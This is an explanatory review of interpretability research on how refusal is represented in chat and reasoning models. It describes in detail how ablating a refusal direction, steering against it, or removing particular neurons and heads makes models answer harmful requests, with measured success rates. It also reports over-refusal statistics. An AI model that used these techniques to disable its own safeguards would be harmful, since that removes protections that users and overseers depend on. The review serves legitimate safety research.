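# Safe behavior in language models: a diffuse default or a localized exception

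## What it means for caution to be a default or an exception

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost anything, whether a cake recipe or a ransom note. Post-training turns that network into an assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the assistant which requests to refuse.

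Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) compare several forms of safety training in *EvalSafetyGap*. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers. In preference training, they collect pairs of answers with one marked as better, then either train a second model to score answers or adjust the assistant directly on the pairs. In Constitutional AI, they write down principles and have a model use them to critique and compare answers.

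All of these methods shape what the model outputs, but they don't determine how refusal works inside it. One model might answer by default and have a detector that triggers refusal of dangerous requests. Another might refuse by default and answer only when something inside it marks the request as acceptable. The two could refuse exactly the same requests, so a user couldn't tell them apart. The difference would appear only when someone damaged the model, manipulated its internals, or trained it further.

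### The parts of a model

Text passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of four small open models that Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studies, has 32 of them. For each token the model keeps a running vector, 4,096 numbers long in this case, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector, computes something and adds the result back. In the simplified form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, one layer does this:

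r′ = r + Attn(r) + MLP(r)

Here r is the input vector and r′ is the output vector. The attention part consists of heads, each of which can bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. This Llama model has 32 heads per layer, or 1,024 in all. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and consists of thousands of neurons per layer, each a single number that varies with the input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

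Heads and neurons are components, places in the network where computation happens. A direction is a vector in the residual stream along which some property varies, such as how strongly the model leans toward refusing. Many components can add to the same direction, so a model's refusals could run along one direction that two hundred heads and neurons jointly produce. Whether that counts as localized depends on whether one counts directions or components. The same ambiguity applies to the best-known result in the area, that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes this result and later complications.

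### Three ways to test a mechanism

Ablation means removing a component or direction to see whether a behavior depends on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two simple ways to ablate a component: zero ablation, which replaces its output with zeros, and mean ablation, which replaces its output with the average over a dataset. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the residual stream that lies along it. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is the current state, the new state is h − (v·h)v.

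Steering adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. A common method takes pairs of examples, one showing a behavior and one showing its opposite, and averages the differences in their activations to get a vector v. The model then runs with x + αv in place of the activation x, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the direction. Strong enough steering also damages the model in other ways. Raj chose steering strengths for seven behaviors, including refusal, under a cap on how much accuracy the model could lose on three general benchmarks. With a cap of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both kept their effect and stayed within the cap on fresh data. With a cap of three points, 72.7% did. A steered model that stops refusing may therefore have lost other abilities too, so a good experiment also tests for those losses.

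Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, which can move a mechanism as well as weaken it. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components carried various tasks (none of them refusal) while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The attention components shifted a good deal, even on tasks the model already handled well, while the MLP components mostly stayed the same. Ablation therefore tests the mechanism a model has now, while fine-tuning also tests how the model changes with further training, so a mechanism could pass an ablation test and still fail a fine-tuning test, or the reverse.

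The usual measure for all three is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies differ in which requests they use, who or what judges success, and how they combine repeated attempts. The last difference alone can outweigh the others. If an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent, its success rate is 10% when scored on a single try, but about 65% when scored on whether any of ten tries works. Comparing results before and after a change within one study is therefore much more informative than comparing results between studies.

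### Three questions that tend to run together

Caution can be a model's default behavior, meaning what it does when no special signal intervenes, or a gated exception, which replaces the default only when a particular internal signal is strong enough.

Where the signal comes from is a separate question. A mechanism is localized if it sits in a few identifiable neurons, heads, layers or directions, and diffuse if it is spread over many components, none of which carries most of the effect. Defaults and exceptions can each be localized or diffuse.

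| | Localized signal | Diffuse signal |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by default | A few parts detect danger and trigger refusal | Many parts each add a little to a danger signal |
| Declines by default | A few parts detect that a request is acceptable and release an answer | Many parts each add a little to a permission signal |

Knowing where a model's safety behavior is located does not determine which row the model belongs in. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), for instance, transplanted weights in two model families and found that most of the refusal behavior that transferred came from MLP layers, especially layers 8 to 11. Those layers could hold a danger detector in a model that is otherwise willing to answer, or a general reluctance that other parts of the network suppress. At least one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, belongs in the lower row, since it declines certain questions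 unless it recognizes the subject.

The last question, which people skip most often, applies only to diffuse mechanisms. It is whether the parts are redundant, so that the behavior survives when some are lost, or jointly necessary, so that it fails when any one is lost. A diffuse mechanism is therefore not always robust.

### Two toy designs

Suppose design A computes a danger signal and answers unless that signal exceeds 1, while design B computes a permission signal and declines unless that signal exceeds 1. A dangerous request sets the danger signal to 3 and the permission signal to 0, and a harmless request sets them to 0 and 3. Both designs therefore decline the dangerous request and answer the harmless one, but their behavior can differ if something interferes with the signals.

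| Change | Design A (danger signal) | Design B (permission signal) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Declines dangerous requests, answers harmless ones | Declines dangerous requests, answers harmless ones |
| Delete the signal (hold it at 0) | Answers everything | Declines everything |
| Force the signal up (hold it at 3) | Declines everything | Answers everything |

Default caution changes which intervention is dangerous but does not remove the danger. B is clearly the safer design under deletion, because it becomes useless but does no harm. Under forcing, A is safer. Someone who can hold B's permission signal at 3 has exactly as much power over B as someone who can delete A's danger signal has over A.

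A third way fine-tuning can compromise either design is by changing its threshold. If A's threshold rises from 1 to 4, a danger signal of 3 no longer triggers anything. If B's falls to −1, every request clears it. The best general argument for B is probably that random damage seems more likely to weaken a signal than to create a false one, but this argument doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which aren't random.

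The toy example also shows how a careless ablation could give the wrong answer about the default. If half the test requests are dangerous and half are harmless, A's danger signal averages 1.5, which is above the threshold. Zero ablation then makes A answer every request and mean ablation makes it decline every request, so the two experiments point to opposite defaults even though they remove the same signal from the same design. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so a researcher can't simply declare zero ablation correct, and has to report what replaced the signal as part of the result.

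### Ten parts

A diffuse refusal mechanism might have ten parts, each of which fails independently with probability 0.1 under some attack. If refusal needs all ten, it survives with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. If any one part is enough, refusal fails only when all ten fail, which happens one time in ten billion. A fully localized mechanism with a single part and the same failure rate survives 90% of the time. So a diffuse mechanism can be far more or far less robust than a localized one, and how widely its parts are spread doesn't determine which.

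In an intermediate case, where refusal needs any seven of the ten parts, it survives about 98.7% of the time. Real networks seem to contain the whole range of cases. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections inside GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, into three kinds as the model predicted which name should come next in a sentence. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. When the connections were jointly necessary, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, but when they were redundant, removing one did almost none. When they were additive, each removal did separate damage, so removing two did much more than removing one. The task is unrelated to safety, and the result doesn't show which kind of connection refusal relies on.

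Removing a model's parts one at a time can also lead a researcher to conclude that no part of a redundant mechanism matters, so removing parts in groups is the better test. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until a researcher ablates the head that normally does the job and then take over much of its work. In one earlier study, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the experimenter could see only 30% of it.

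The one-in-ten-billion figure is doubtful because it depends entirely on the parts failing independently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety in autonomous systems, warns that copies of a component remain vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components. Suppose that one time in twenty, a single cause disables all ten parts. The chance of survival drops to 95%, and adding another ninety parts with the same weakness would not raise it. Ten refusal mechanisms learned from the same training examples might well fail on the same inputs.

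### What each arrangement costs in ordinary use

In ordinary use, most requests are harmless and nobody is ablating the model, so everyday errors matter too. Cautious models are notorious for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous and that, in either design, the signal fails to appear 2% of the time when it should. Ignoring false alarms, Design A, which answers unless it detects danger, would answer 2 dangerous requests, while Design B, which declines unless it detects that a request is safe, would decline 198 harmless ones. Declining by default produces more errors here because the permission signal is needed for 9,900 requests and the danger signal for only 100.

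B's mistakes are easier to notice, though. A user who gets no answer to a harmless question will complain, and the developer can collect such cases and train on them. A's mistakes look like good service to the person who receives the answer, so the developer may never hear about them. Other fields have accepted the drawbacks of B's approach where the stakes justify it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how interlocks and permits restrict when and how the Large Hadron Collider may run, which can delay experiments and reduce their detector time.

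The toy example may overstate how much real models face this trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance (unsafe answers to toxic prompts) in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two (−0.03). On one benchmark, built around harmless prompts that look risky, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests and complied unsafely with 0.3% of the toxic ones. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 29.7%. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures, while Airavata, an Indian model, did poorly on both, with 40.7% and 11.7%. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. It also doesn't prove that the model follows design B, since a model that answers by default but has an oversensitive danger detector would refuse many harmless requests too.

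Localization makes a fault easier to find and correct, but it also makes a safeguard easier to damage. *Localizing Safety Alignment* offers the concentration of refusal in a few layers as a plausible explanation of why safety training is so brittle. Redundancy helps protect a safeguard from damage but makes its errors harder to correct. If any of ten parts can trigger a refusal, and all ten have wrongly learned to refuse questions about household chemistry, the developer has to correct all ten before the model will answer them.

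The remaining questions are empirical. Experiments could test which of these arrangements keeps the most of its caution when people ablate, fine-tune or steer real models. They could also test whether training can make declining the default at all without more over-refusal than users would tolerate.

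## One activation direction that controls refusal in chat models

The first strong evidence for a localized exception came from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They examined 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the model answered harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Researchers have since found similar directions in newer models.

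### Finding the direction

The method subtracts one average from another. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the user's request. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, so they are the same for every request. For each layer l, and for each of these token positions, the researchers then computed

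r(l) = μ(l) − ν(l)

where μ(l) is the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν(l) is the average over the harmless ones. The result is the difference-in-means direction. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the difference would be (4, 0). The second number drops out because it doesn't vary with harm. In a real model, most of what the two sets have in common, such as being short instructions in English, drops out in the same way.

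This gives many candidate vectors per model, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate examples. The chosen vector came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might only represent the "I" or "As" that opens most refusals. Removing such a direction would block the usual wording but reveal little about the decision to refuse.

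The subtraction can't show what the direction represents, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused. The vector might represent danger, the decision to refuse, or some mixture. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and use "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does.

### Removing it and adding it

The researchers ablated the direction at every layer and token while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions. In Llama 3 8B, the share of responses containing a standard refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. Llama Guard 2, a separate model that classifies content, rated 97% of responses safe before the ablation and 15% after. The two measures differ because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when the researchers asked an altered Llama 3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it responded that the Earth is round.

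To test whether adding r causes refusal, they added it only at the layer it was extracted from while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. Models that would normally answer refused. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't help because yoga might be dangerous. The reply fitted the topic, so the direction seems to act before the model's wording is determined.

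Removing the direction did little damage to general ability. The table compares scores before and after removal on MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
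| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Qwen 7B was one of two models with clear losses outside TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, all 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a cautious model tends to correct the question. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the normal Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the altered one speculated about the government's motives. So the direction probably affects some caution short of outright refusal.

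### Does the model answer by default?

Both results match design A, the toy model that answers unless it detects danger. If these chat models had declined by default and needed the direction to answer, deleting it would have made them refuse even harmless requests. Instead, they kept nearly all their abilities, which suggests that refusal is a small addition to a model that otherwise answers.

Arditi and colleagues looked at four base models, which have been through pretraining but not chat training, and found that harmful instructions already produced activations along the refusal direction, while harmless ones mostly didn't. Safety training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a distinction the model could already make. It's less clear that base models answer every request by default until safety training overrides this. A base model may respond to a question with another question,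 and earlier work cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests on their own.

The argument from removal also has a gap. Suppose a model computes a permission signal as 3 minus its danger signal, and declines unless permission exceeds 1. A dangerous request with a danger signal of 3 leaves permission at 0, so the model declines. Deleting the danger signal raises permission to 3, and the model answers. This model answers only when its permission signal is high enough, yet removing the danger signal has the same effect as in design A. To tell the two designs apart, an experimenter would have to find the permission signal and delete it. An answering default is still the simpler reading, because the 2024 results can be explained without a permission signal.

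Later work helps separate recognizing harm from refusing. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the instruction tokens and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after them. Some attacks suppressed refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) describes a similar separation in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 24 layers. A simple classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy using the activations at layer 7, but refusal wasn't determined until around layer 20. Removing internal features that respond only to harmful prompts eliminated refusal, but inserting the same features into harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength. Detecting harm is thus necessary for refusal in this model but not enough to cause it.

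Llama 2 can still refuse harmful requests after the direction is removed if it has its default system prompt, text its developers supplied to go before the conversation and ask for safe answers. With the direction removed and no system prompt, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With the default prompt, it complied with only 22.6%. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The prompt evidently produced refusals that didn't depend on the missing direction. Qwen 7B, by contrast, complied with 75.5% of the requests even when the researchers gave it Llama 2's prompt.

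### Several directions, each able to weaken refusal

Subtracting two averages always returns one vector, so this method can't show that only one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions with gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments used to train neural networks. They looked for a direction that raises refusal steadily as more of it is added, makes the model answer harmful requests when removed, and leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. Across models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the resulting directions did about 40% less damage on TruthfulQA than removing the difference-in-means directions. Part of the damage measured in 2024 therefore came from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

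They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone, in their sense, is the set of all vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between two arrows at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from each cone and tested them. Every model had cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal, although the weakest directions got worse as dimensions were added, especially in small models. Five is still a small number next to the 5,120 dimensions of the residual stream in Qwen 2.5 14B.

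Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix them. When the researchers removed one refusal direction, another at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Several directions passed, and removing any of them defeated refusal far more often than removing a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional direction removed, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction.

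So refusal is less localized than the 2024 title suggests, but it isn't necessarily more robust. The directions don't seem to be redundant, since each removal weakened refusal and further removals weakened it more. Chen, Yang and colleagues found the same additive pattern among some connections in GPT-2 small. An attacker could therefore weaken refusal by targeting any of several independent directions.

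One reason for caution is that an optimizer can find directions that a model never uses on its own. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changing the input text could also suppress one of their directions, so at least that one responds to the input. Another reason is that they trained all the directions toward the same target answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. A search with more varied targets might find mechanisms that differ more.

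### Eleven kinds of refusal and one shared control

Models decline requests for many reasons besides danger, such as lacking a tool or needing more details. Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities, incomplete questions and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or ability.

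Adding the directions had much the same effect regardless of category. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each unaltered model refused half of each kind. With any of the eleven directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Results in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B were mostly similar, but the direction for incomplete questions raised refusal of harmful prompts to only 65% in Llama and left it at 50% in Qwen.

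The explanation for refusing did vary with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as human led to replies about not being a person, while the direction for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports the same pattern for refusals based on lack of knowledge and refusals based on safety. Either direction generally increased refusal, most strongly in Llama models, but in a matched pair of prompts, one led to more text about what the model didn't know and the other to more text about safety.

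Removing a direction gave a different result. The table shows how many refusals of harmful prompts became answers when Joad and colleagues removed either a single category's direction or one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories.

| Model | Weakest single category | Strongest single category | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
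| Qwen 7B | 0.9% | 73.5% | 87.1% |

Geometry can explain why adding a category's direction works so much better than removing it. Suppose each direction is an equal blend of a shared refusal direction c and a part unique to that category, and all these parts are perpendicular to c and to each other. Any two categories' directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what the researchers measured. Adding any of these directions also adds some of c, so any of them will cause refusal if added strongly enough. But removing one takes away only half of a signal that lies along c. Averaging all eleven directions largely cancels the unique parts, so removing the average takes away eleven twelfths of the signal.

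The features inside the models fit this account fairly well. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers. The percentages in the table are less reliable than the overall contrast, because they also report that removing the safety direction made refusals collapse on safety prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% of refusals that this direction reversed in Gemma.

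The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the claim that a single direction controls refusal. One well-chosen direction can switch off most refusals, although many directions can cause them. Models also represent each reason for refusing differently, and a direction computed from one category of refusal may capture only part of what the categories share.

### Many writers and some backups

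Many components can also write to the same direction, so finding a direction doesn't locate refusal in one part of the model. Arditi and colleagues measured how much each component of Qwen 1.8B contributed to the refusal direction and identified the top eight contributors among the attention heads. Appending a string of text that defeats refusal interfered with these heads. They shifted their attention from the harmful request to the string, and their contributions to the direction dropped sharply.

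A 2026 replication on Llama 3.1 8B tested whether layer 12, which supplies the best direction, is special. Removing layer 12's direction at every layer made the model answer 97% of harmful requests. Removing each layer's own direction at that layer gave the same rate, and skipping layer 12 gave 98%. So an attacker can bypass refusal without intervening at layer 12, and the attack doesn't depend on any single layer's direction.

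This experiment counts more against refusal being redundant across layers than for it. Refusal failed when only layer 12 kept its direction and the other 31 layers lost theirs, perhaps because the very next layer erased most of what layer 12 had passed on. To show redundancy, the experimenter would have to damage only one or a few layers and find that refusal survives. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing difference-in-means directions from several layers together worked no better than removing one, which suggests that they are mostly the same signal read at different depths.

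In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found better evidence of redundancy. They used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction. From these they selected smaller sets whose removal made Llama answer 70% of 861 harmful prompts and Gemma answer 33%. Surprisingly, 77 of the 110 features in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma weren't active on the prompts in question.

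When the researchers left these silent features out of the removal, the number of successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Removing a feature that is already at zero should do nothing, so some of the silent features must have switched on after others were removed, acting as backups like the attention heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

Refusal can have backup features and still depend on one direction, probably because the backups also write to that direction. Prakash and colleagues had chosen the features for their closeness to the refusal direction, so removing the whole direction at every layer would block both the regular features and their replacements. The backups protect refusal when a single feature fails, but they offer little protection when someone blocks the direction they all write to.

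### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has a bank of small networks (the experts) in place of one MLP, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that this design did not scatter control of refusal across the experts. They subtracted a difference-in-means direction in three open models, under three different system prompt settings, and got answers to between 66% and 94% of harmful requests. With no system prompt, the share that gpt-oss-20b answered rose from 10% to 94%. The OLMoE result is weaker evidence, since the unaltered model already answered 64% of the requests. COAI Research likewise found that a single direction captured almost all the control that steering had over refusal in gpt-oss-20b, although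 the standard chat template made steering much less effective.

Marbut and colleagues then computed directions from the output of individual experts. When they could choose any layer and token position, the best single expert's direction recovered 78% of the full effect on average. When they used the same layer and position as the full direction, it recovered 54%. Because they searched many experts, layers and strengths for the most effective combination, these figures show how much control one expert's direction can provide, not how much one expert normally contributes. Knowing which experts the router used more often for harmful prompts also did little to identify the effective directions, except in gpt-oss-20b.

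In the tests with a fixed location, directions from the experts recovered 76% of the full effect with no system prompt, but only 46% with one that asked for safe behavior. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts carry the refusals learned in training and attention carries those the prompt asks for. They didn't isolate attention to test this, but it would fit the system prompt's effect on Llama 2.

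Reasoning models are harder for the single-direction account to explain because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model against refusal while varying what happened to its chain of thought.

| Steering | Reasoning | Requests answered |
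|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Against refusal | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Against refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Against refusal | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

The written reasoning helps to maintain refusal, since steering worked far less often when the original reasoning stayed in place. It can also weaken refusal. In the last row, reasoning from a steered run led the model to answer almost half the requests even after the steering had stopped. The activations and the text are therefore partly redundant safeguards, because the model still refused more than half of the requests when only one of them was compromised.

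But the activations and the written reasoning aren't independent safeguards. In ordinary use a model generates its reasoning from its activations, so steering that begins before the reasoning corrupts both. Refusal then survived in only 6% of cases. That is about as weak as refusal in the older chat models, which had no written reasoning.

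## Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B and the attention heads that route refusal

Finding a refusal direction doesn't reveal which parts of a model produce it. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) searched for those parts one neuron at a time in Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 350,208 MLP neurons in 36 layers. They found 50 neurons, or 0.014% of the total, whose removal changed the form of 80% of the model's responses to 520 harmful prompts. Only 3 of the 520 responses became harmful compliance. Refusal in this model is therefore extremely localized when judged by the form of the responses, but the 50 neurons hardly affect whether the content is harmful.

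### Scoring the first word

Chat models usually commit to refusing or answering with their first token. Refusals tend to open with "I" or "Sorry", and answers with "Sure" or "Here". Before choosing a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and higher logits make a token more likely. Liu and colleagues used these to define a refusal score:

F = (average logit of refusal tokens) − (average logit of compliance tokens)

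A positive F predicts a refusal. On harmful prompts, the sign of F matched the model's response in 94% to 100% of cases across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

To find the neurons behind F, they ran 16 harmful prompts twice, once as written and once in a version altered so that the model would recognize the dangerous words less easily. They then ranked every neuron by the size of

I = c × Δa

where c, the coupling, is how much one unit of the neuron's activation adds to F, and Δa, the response, is how much its activation changed between the two runs. If a neuron has a coupling of 0.5 and its activation falls from 4 to 1, I is −1.5, so the neuron accounts for a drop of 1.5 in F. A neuron that reacts strongly but has no coupling scores zero, and so does a strongly coupled neuron that never reacts.

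The top 50 neurons were concentrated in the last fifth of the network. Setting their output to zero cut F by 64% on the original 16 prompts and by 57% on 200 new ones, while zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by only 0.2%. In the reverse test, Liu and colleagues copied the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into the model's runs on six harmless prompts, and the model refused all six.

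### Wording and decision

Before the removal, the model typically declined to help and then added that hacking into someone's computer is illegal and unethical. Afterwards, it started directly with the warning. Of the 520 responses, 296 (57%) changed in this way. Another 96 (18%) were hard to classify, and the 3 that counted as harmful compliance (0.6%) all included disclaimers about illegality. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control how the model words a refusal rather than whether it refuses. The model still gave the warnings after the removal of 500 neurons.

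F is poorly suited to detecting this difference. After a 64% cut, its average was still positive, which should predict refusal, yet most responses no longer opened with the standard refusal. Many began instead with a word such as "Hacking", which is in neither list. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar score on Qwen3-1.7B and describes that score as measuring a lexical margin rather than the safety of the completed answer.

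Liu and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between wording and content in Qwen3.5-2B. They removed ten neurons that helped the model correct false claims, then asked it to confirm that London is the capital of France. Its first word changed from disagreement to agreement, but it went on to explain that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris.

The figure of 3 in 520 may be too high, because in the one example of harmful compliance the paper prints, the model calls the requested software illegal and unethical. It may also be too low, because some of the 96 unclear responses had begun to do what the prompt asked, such as writing an article denying climate change. If all 96 had ended in harmful compliance, the total would be 99, or 19%. In a separate test on the original 16 prompts, the model refused 14 before the removal, and the paper counts 12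 of those as switching to compliance. That test used responses of only 60 tokens, and its scoring may have treated warnings as compliance. Still, the two results are hard to reconcile. Checking longer responses for usable harmful content would give a more reliable answer than either test.

The 50 neurons also don't contribute equally to every kind of refusal. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with prompts about suicide, about a third of the top neurons were different, and the most important general refusal neuron wasn't in the top 500. Removing the general set made seven of 17 suicide-related responses firmer, perhaps because some of those neurons soften the phrasing.

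### Opposition circuits and routing circuits

Liu and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing two kinds of circuit, or connected parts that together produce a behavior. In an opposition circuit, post-training works against a tendency of the pretrained model, such as going along with a request. The tendency continues along the residual stream, and a small group of late neurons writes a signal against it. Removing those neurons should bring the tendency back. Routing circuits handle behaviors that post-training didn't oppose, such as which language to answer in. Attention heads in many parts of the model determine the behavior from the input, and the late neurons react to the result without controlling it.

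Refusing harmful requests and resisting sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's false claims) were the only two of eight behaviors in Qwen3-4B that depended on their top 50 neurons. Removing as many as 200 language neurons never made the model answer an English prompt in Chinese. But adding a direction to the residual stream made it do so on 99.1% of 580 prompts, so a behavior can be easy to steer even when removing neurons has no effect on it.

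An opposition circuit is a gated exception to a default of answering. Two of the paper's results fit this description poorly. With the neurons removed, the model mostly gave warnings rather than complying, so the behavior beneath the standard refusal was also cautious. And in the base version of a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, F was already about +4 on harmful prompts, compared with about +16 after post-training. Post-training seems to have strengthened an existing lean toward refusal rather than reversed a lean toward compliance. The base figure is weak evidence, though, since "I" can open many sentences that aren't refusals.

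The effect of removing 50 neurons varied widely between models.

| Model | Fall in F after removing 50 neurons |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that Qwen concentrates refusal in late neurons, Llama carries more of it along the residual stream, and Gemma's extra normalization steps, which rescale each layer's output, protect refusal from this kind of removal. Results within the Gemma family are inconsistent, however, since Gemma 4 also showed no effect but Gemma 3 showed one. Part of the difference between Qwen and Llama comes from the search method. On Llama 3.2 3B, neurons chosen by perturbation probing cut F by 34%, compared with 49% for neurons chosen by a gradient-based method.

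The researchers also compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training. Every change above their threshold was in the attention weights, and none was in the 50 neurons they had identified. Post-training may therefore have adjusted attention heads to send a danger signal to existing neurons.

### A gate head and its amplifiers

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for such heads. Frank uses "routing" more broadly than Liu and colleagues do. In an earlier paper, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Frank uses the word for the learned step that turns a detected concept into a policy, such as refusing, evading or answering. So refusal can be an opposition circuit in Liu and colleagues' terms and still depend on routing in Frank's.

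Frank describes four stages in Qwen3-8B. By layers 15 and 16, the model has detected sensitive content, and the strength of the signal depends on context as well as keywords. One attention head in layer 17, the gate, attends to the sensitive word and writes a signal into the residual stream. Heads in layers 22 and 23, the amplifiers, strengthen that signal without attending to the content again. Many components in layers 30 to 35 then turn it into a preference for particular output words.

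The gate is hard to find because it and the amplifiers together directly supply less than 1% of the final signal. Frank identified it by interchange, which means running the model on a sensitive prompt but replacing one head's activation with its activation on a matched harmless prompt. If the refusal signal weakens, the head was carrying information about the sensitive content. Frank also tested the opposite swap to see whether the head's activation from the sensitive prompt could start the signal on a harmless one. The layer 17 head had the strongest combined result of the heads tested.

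These effects are real but small. Swapping the gate's activation reduced the signal by 1.1%, and the opposite swap raised it by 0.3%. Removing the gate weakened five of six amplifiers by 5% to 26% and strengthened the sixth. Frank calls the gate causally necessary, meaning that it reliably affects the signal, not that refusal fails without it. In Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, removing a single head didn't change behavior, but removing 26 together eliminated 40% of refusals on 30 prompts, as one would expect if the mechanism were partly redundant.

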